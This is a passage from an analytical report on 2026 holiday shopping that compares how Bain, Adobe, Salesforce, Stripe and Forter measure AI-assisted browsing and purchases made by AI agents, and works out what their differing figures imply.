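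Someone who buys everything on Amazon but asks ChatGPT whether a chess set suits a nine-year-old could truthfully answer yes to Microsoft's question, yet would have no reason to name an AI platform in Bain's survey. Questions that list several uses also remind people of activities they might not have counted as using AI. The three most common uses in Impact's survey were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions. People also planned to use AI to summarise reviews and check stock in local shops.

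"AI" is also vaguer than "generative AI platforms such as ChatGPT". Google now puts AI answers in its search results, and Amazon has built an assistant into its shop, so a person could expect to use AI without opening a chatbot.

Bain's own estimates vary with the question asked. In November 2025, it reported that 30% to 45% of US consumers used generative AI to research and compare products, about twice the share that planned to start their holiday shopping with it.

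Some of the difference between Deloitte's 33% and Impact's 69% could come from the year of each survey. Deloitte's figure was double its 2024 figure, so a survey with the same wording would probably have found a higher share in 2026. The year doesn't explain the difference between Bain's 24% and Impact's result, because those two figures date from within weeks of each other.

These figures don't measure how many people wanted an agent to buy for them. *Holiday shoppers only want a dash of AI for the gift hunt* (James, 2026) reports that shoppers used AI to compare prices and narrow down gift ideas but still wanted to control the purchase. Bain found in 2025 that half of consumers were cautious about letting AI make a purchase entirely by itself.

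### Four things that "shopping with AI" can mean

The published numbers measure four different things. The woman buying a chess set for her nephew could count towards any of them.

| Measure | What she would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use AI | Tell a survey that she plans to use it | Bain's 24% |
| Visits from AI services | Click a link to the chess shop in a chatbot or AI browser | Adobe's 91% growth on Cyber Monday |
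| Sales influenced by AI | Buy a chess clock that the shop's software recommended | Salesforce's forecast of $75.8 billion |
| Orders paid for by an agent | Have an agent complete the checkout | Stripe's $20 million |

People in one of these groups aren't necessarily in the one before it. She could buy the recommended clock without having planned to use AI or visited a chatbot. If her agent opened the shop's website by itself, she would never click a link.

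### How Adobe counts visits from AI

Adobe, whose software many retailers use to measure website activity, has the most useful data on visits. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) is based on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when a consumer arrives by clicking a link in an AI chat service or browser. It compares those visits with those from other sources, such as email, social media and paid search.

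This method probably misses a lot of shopping done with AI. If ChatGPT recommends a chess set and the user types the shop's name into her browser, Adobe has no click from ChatGPT to record. A purchase on Google's own checkout screen involves no visit to the shop's site. Agents such as Muse load pages themselves, so their visits probably aren't counted either, though Adobe doesn't explain how it treats them.

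On Cyber Monday, 30 November, AI traffic was 91% higher than a year earlier and 1,373% higher than two years earlier. These figures imply growth of about 670% between 2024 and 2025, so the growth rate fell sharply in 2026, although the absolute increase was slightly larger. For every 100 visits from AI services on Cyber Monday 2024, there were about 770 in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026.

Before the season, Adobe expected AI traffic to double, according to Vartabedian's *Consumer AI use a boon for the holidays as AI traffic doubles* (2026). Traffic grew 100% on Black Friday, according to Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), and a little less on Cyber Monday.

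The bigger surprise was how much more these visitors bought. The next table compares them with visitors from other sources on Cyber Monday.

| Visitors from AI services, compared with others | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent browsing | 36% more | 94% more |
| Pages viewed per visit | 2% more | 47% more |
| Likelihood of leaving immediately | 29% lower | 51% lower |
| Conversion (the share of visits that end in a purchase) | 17% higher | 72% higher |
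| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 103% higher |

Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value. In 2026, AI visitors generated 2.03 times as much revenue per visit as other visitors and converted at 1.72 times the rate, which implies that their orders were about 18% larger. The same calculation for 2025 gives 15%, so nearly all of the improvement came from AI visitors' higher relative conversion rate rather than larger orders.

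The comparison doesn't establish that AI makes people buy more. Someone who has spent ten minutes discussing chess sets with ChatGPT has already done much of her choosing and clicks through when she is close to a decision, while someone else may click on an advertisement out of curiosity. The AI visitor would be more likely to buy even if the chatbot had no influence on her.

The change since 2025 is harder to explain this way, because AI visitors had presumably done some research before arriving in both years. Chatbots may have become better at sending people to the right product, the kind of people who use them may have changed, or retailers may have improved the pages that AI services link to. Adobe's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

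Adobe's figures also fit with Walmart's poor results from Instant Checkout, where customers bought far less often inside ChatGPT than after clicking through to Walmart's site. Adobe measures people who clicked through, so both results suggest that a chatbot can work well for choosing a product but less well for paying for it.

AI services still sent less than 1% of retailers' total traffic, according to a Bain analysis reported by Retail Times, although they accounted for up to a quarter of referral traffic at some retailers. If AI services had sent 1% of visits on Cyber Monday, and each had brought in 103% more revenue than other visits, they would have produced about 2% of online sales, or roughly $310 million. The share could be higher if AI traffic has grown past 1% since Bain's analysis. For comparison, Adobe attributed 31.5% of Cyber Monday's online revenue to paid search and 4.5% to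 social media.

### Online sales from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday

Americans spent more online than Adobe had predicted. The table gives Adobe's totals for the five days, with the 2025 amounts worked out from the growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving | $6.4 billion | $7.1 billion | 10.4% |
| Black Friday | $11.8 billion | $13.1 billion | 11.1% |
| The weekend | $11.8 billion | $12.8 billion | 8.8% |
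| Cyber Monday | $14.2 billion | $15.6 billion | 9.5% |
| All five days | $44.2 billion | $48.6 billion | 9.9% |

Adobe had forecast $15.1 billion for Cyber Monday, an increase of 6.2%. Black Friday also beat its forecast, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Americans pour $13.1B into Black Friday online shopping, beating expectations*. Ewen (2026) reported in *Consumers aren’t just buying gifts this holiday season* that Adobe expected online spending to top $275 billion for the whole season. The season was still under way in early December, so that forecast could not yet be checked.

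AI probably contributed little to the growth in total sales. Online spending on Cyber Monday rose by about $1.4 billion. Even if AI services sent 1% of visits, a generous estimate, those visits would account for only $310 million in sales, and many of those shoppers would have bought the same things anyway. Adobe credits early, competitive deals for the strong growth on Thanksgiving and Black Friday. Higher prices also contributed, since these totals are not adjusted for inflation, which Bain put at 3.4%.

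### What Salesforce means by "influenced"

Salesforce attributes far more money to AI than anyone else. It sells software that runs online shops and customer service, including AI agents for retailers. After Cyber Week 2025, Salesforce (2025) announced that AI and agents had driven $67 billion in sales worldwide and influenced 20% of all purchases.

The influence came through "personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service". Online shops were suggesting products long before ChatGPT existed. A shopper who adds a chess clock because it appeared under "you may also like" can therefore count, even if she has never used a chatbot and doesn't know that AI chose the suggestion. A shopper who asks a shop's automated assistant about delivery times and then places an order can also count.

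In both cases the AI usually belongs to the shop. A recommendation engine is part of how the shop sells, whereas an outside assistant such as Muse could make part of the decision for the customer. Adding the two together gives a large total, but it is a poor measure of agentic commerce.

Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of sales in 2026, 13% more than in 2025 and 21% of the worldwide total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Salesforce's data on retail sites showed visits from AI growing by 104%. If visits from AI double while AI-influenced sales grow by 13%, most of those sales must come from something other than the new visitors.

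The share has also hardly changed. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* attributes $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion spent online in the whole 2025 season to AI and agents, which is again about 20%. Such a fairly steady share suggests that the measure mostly reflects recommendation engines, because a measure of something as new as AI shopping agents should have risen quickly in 2026.

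Salesforce put US online sales in Cyber Week 2025 at $79.6 billion, while Adobe put them at $44.2 billion. Salesforce's Cyber Week starts on the Tuesday before Thanksgiving and has seven days, two more than Adobe's, but that can't explain the whole $35 billion difference. Even if people had spent as much on each of the two extra days as on Cyber Monday, that would have added only $28 billion. The two companies must also differ in which sales they include or how they estimate them, so it is safer to compare each company's figures with its own from the year before.

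Salesforce expected 2026 sales of $357 billion worldwide and $84 billion in the US, each up about 6%. *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026) also reported the worldwide forecast.

Some early results were available by the first days of December. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reports that Salesforce put the growth in US AI traffic at 67%, well below Adobe's 91% to 100%. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, a figure that appears to come from Salesforce. This is close to the 24% who told Bain they planned to, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of AI or the same shoppers.

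The Agile Brand Guide also reports that brands with their own AI shopping agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. For example, a brand with an agent might have grown by 10% while a traditional retailer grew by about 6%. Before Cyber Week, Salesforce had been advertising that such brands grew seven times as fast. Neither comparison shows that the agents caused the growth, because a company that can afford a new shopping agent may also have better products, more advertising or a larger online business.

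### Orders that agents paid for

The clearest figure for purchases by AI agents comes from Stripe, which recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report quoted in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That equals 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. The share of the 2026 total would be even smaller if Stripe's business grew.

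Brian Stempeck, a co-founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, was happier with it, noting that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

Stripe's total is probably too low even for its own customers. Stripe can easily recognise an order that an AI agent pays for with Link, Stripe's digital wallet, but an agent that types an ordinary card number into a shop's payment form is much harder to tell from a person.

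Forter, one of the fraud-prevention companies working with OpenAI, looks for agents across its network of merchants. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an agent completes for a shopper, from finding the product to paying for it. It excludes orders from people who ask a chatbot for ideas and then buy the product themselves. From 26 to 30 November, Forter recorded 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season.

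This growth started from a very small base. Huxiu reports that agents accounted for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions. If that figure applies to Forter's network, agents' share in 2025 would have been about one order in 50,000. Some of the growth may also come from better detection. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Forter began detecting Muse's orders only on 21 September. Forter could therefore have missed purchases in the agent's first two weeks.

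Huxiu also reports that agents accounted for 0.2% of spending, which is hard to reconcile with Forter's other data. Forter's average agent order was worth $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. At those averages, if agents placed 0.4% of orders, they should have accounted for nearly 0.9% of spending. The 0.4% and 0.2% figures may come from a different group of merchants than the order values, or one of the two percentages may be wrong.

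A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Americans spent $41.5 billion online from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, by Adobe's count.

| Agents' share of spending | Basis for the share | Implied US total over four days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Stripe's agent orders against its 2025 payments | $21 million |
| 0.2% | Huxiu's share of value | $83 million |
| 0.9% | Huxiu's share of orders, adjusted for Forter's order sizes | $370 million |

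The highest estimate is almost 18 times the lowest, and all three extrapolate from particular companies' data to the whole country. Even the highest is less than $1 of every $100 spent.

Agents' orders may be larger because people use agents for more expensive things. According to Huxiu, the average order was $509 for travel, $250 for physical goods and $119 for food and drink. An agent saves more work when someone is comparing six laptops than when they are reordering toothpaste. Early users may also have more money than the average shopper, in which case the average order would fall as agents became more common.

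Most agents used the shops' ordinary web pages. Only 20% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol. The other 80% had to get past firewalls and fraud systems just as a person's order would, which is perhaps the best evidence that those systems mattered that season.

### Muse's lead and the Wallet's small audience

Muse placed more orders than all the other agents together. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its share on Forter's network was 53% from 22 to 28 November. On Forter's dashboard for 18 to 24 November, Muse had 51%, SpaceX's Grok 22%, ChatGPT 18%, a start-up called Instinct 4%, the older ChatGPT agent 3% and Google 2%. Google's share may be low partly because its customers press the pay button themselves, and Forter might not count those as agent orders.

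Muse did this even though Amazon was blocking it. It helped that Muse was free and open to anyone in the US and Canada, and people had downloaded it more than 20 million times by the end of November. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person can install an app on two devices or never open it again.

ChatGPT has many more users than Muse, but hardly any of them could use ChatGPT Wallet, which was open only to US adults on the Pro plan with an eligible card. Nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had a paid plan, so more than nine in ten were ineligible because they didn't subscribe.

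OpenAI hasn't published the number of Pro subscribers, so the table uses invented shares to give an idea of the scale. It is based on the assumption that a third of Pro subscribers met the other conditions.

| Share of paying users on Pro | People who could use the Wallet | Share of ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 330,000 | 0.03% |
| 5% | About 1.7 million | 0.14% |
| 10% | About 3.3 million | 0.28% |

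Even on the highest assumption, fewer than three in a thousand ChatGPT users could have paid with the Wallet on Black Friday. Users had only had it for two weeks, and to pay with it they had to add a card, trust a dot with a purchase and find a shop that allowed dots to buy there.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of Wallet purchases. Forter's 18% figure for ChatGPT doesn't show how users paid, and Stripe's $20 million covers agents from several companies. At Forter's average of $218 an order, Stripe's total would be about 92,000 orders over four days. The Wallet could account for anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of them.
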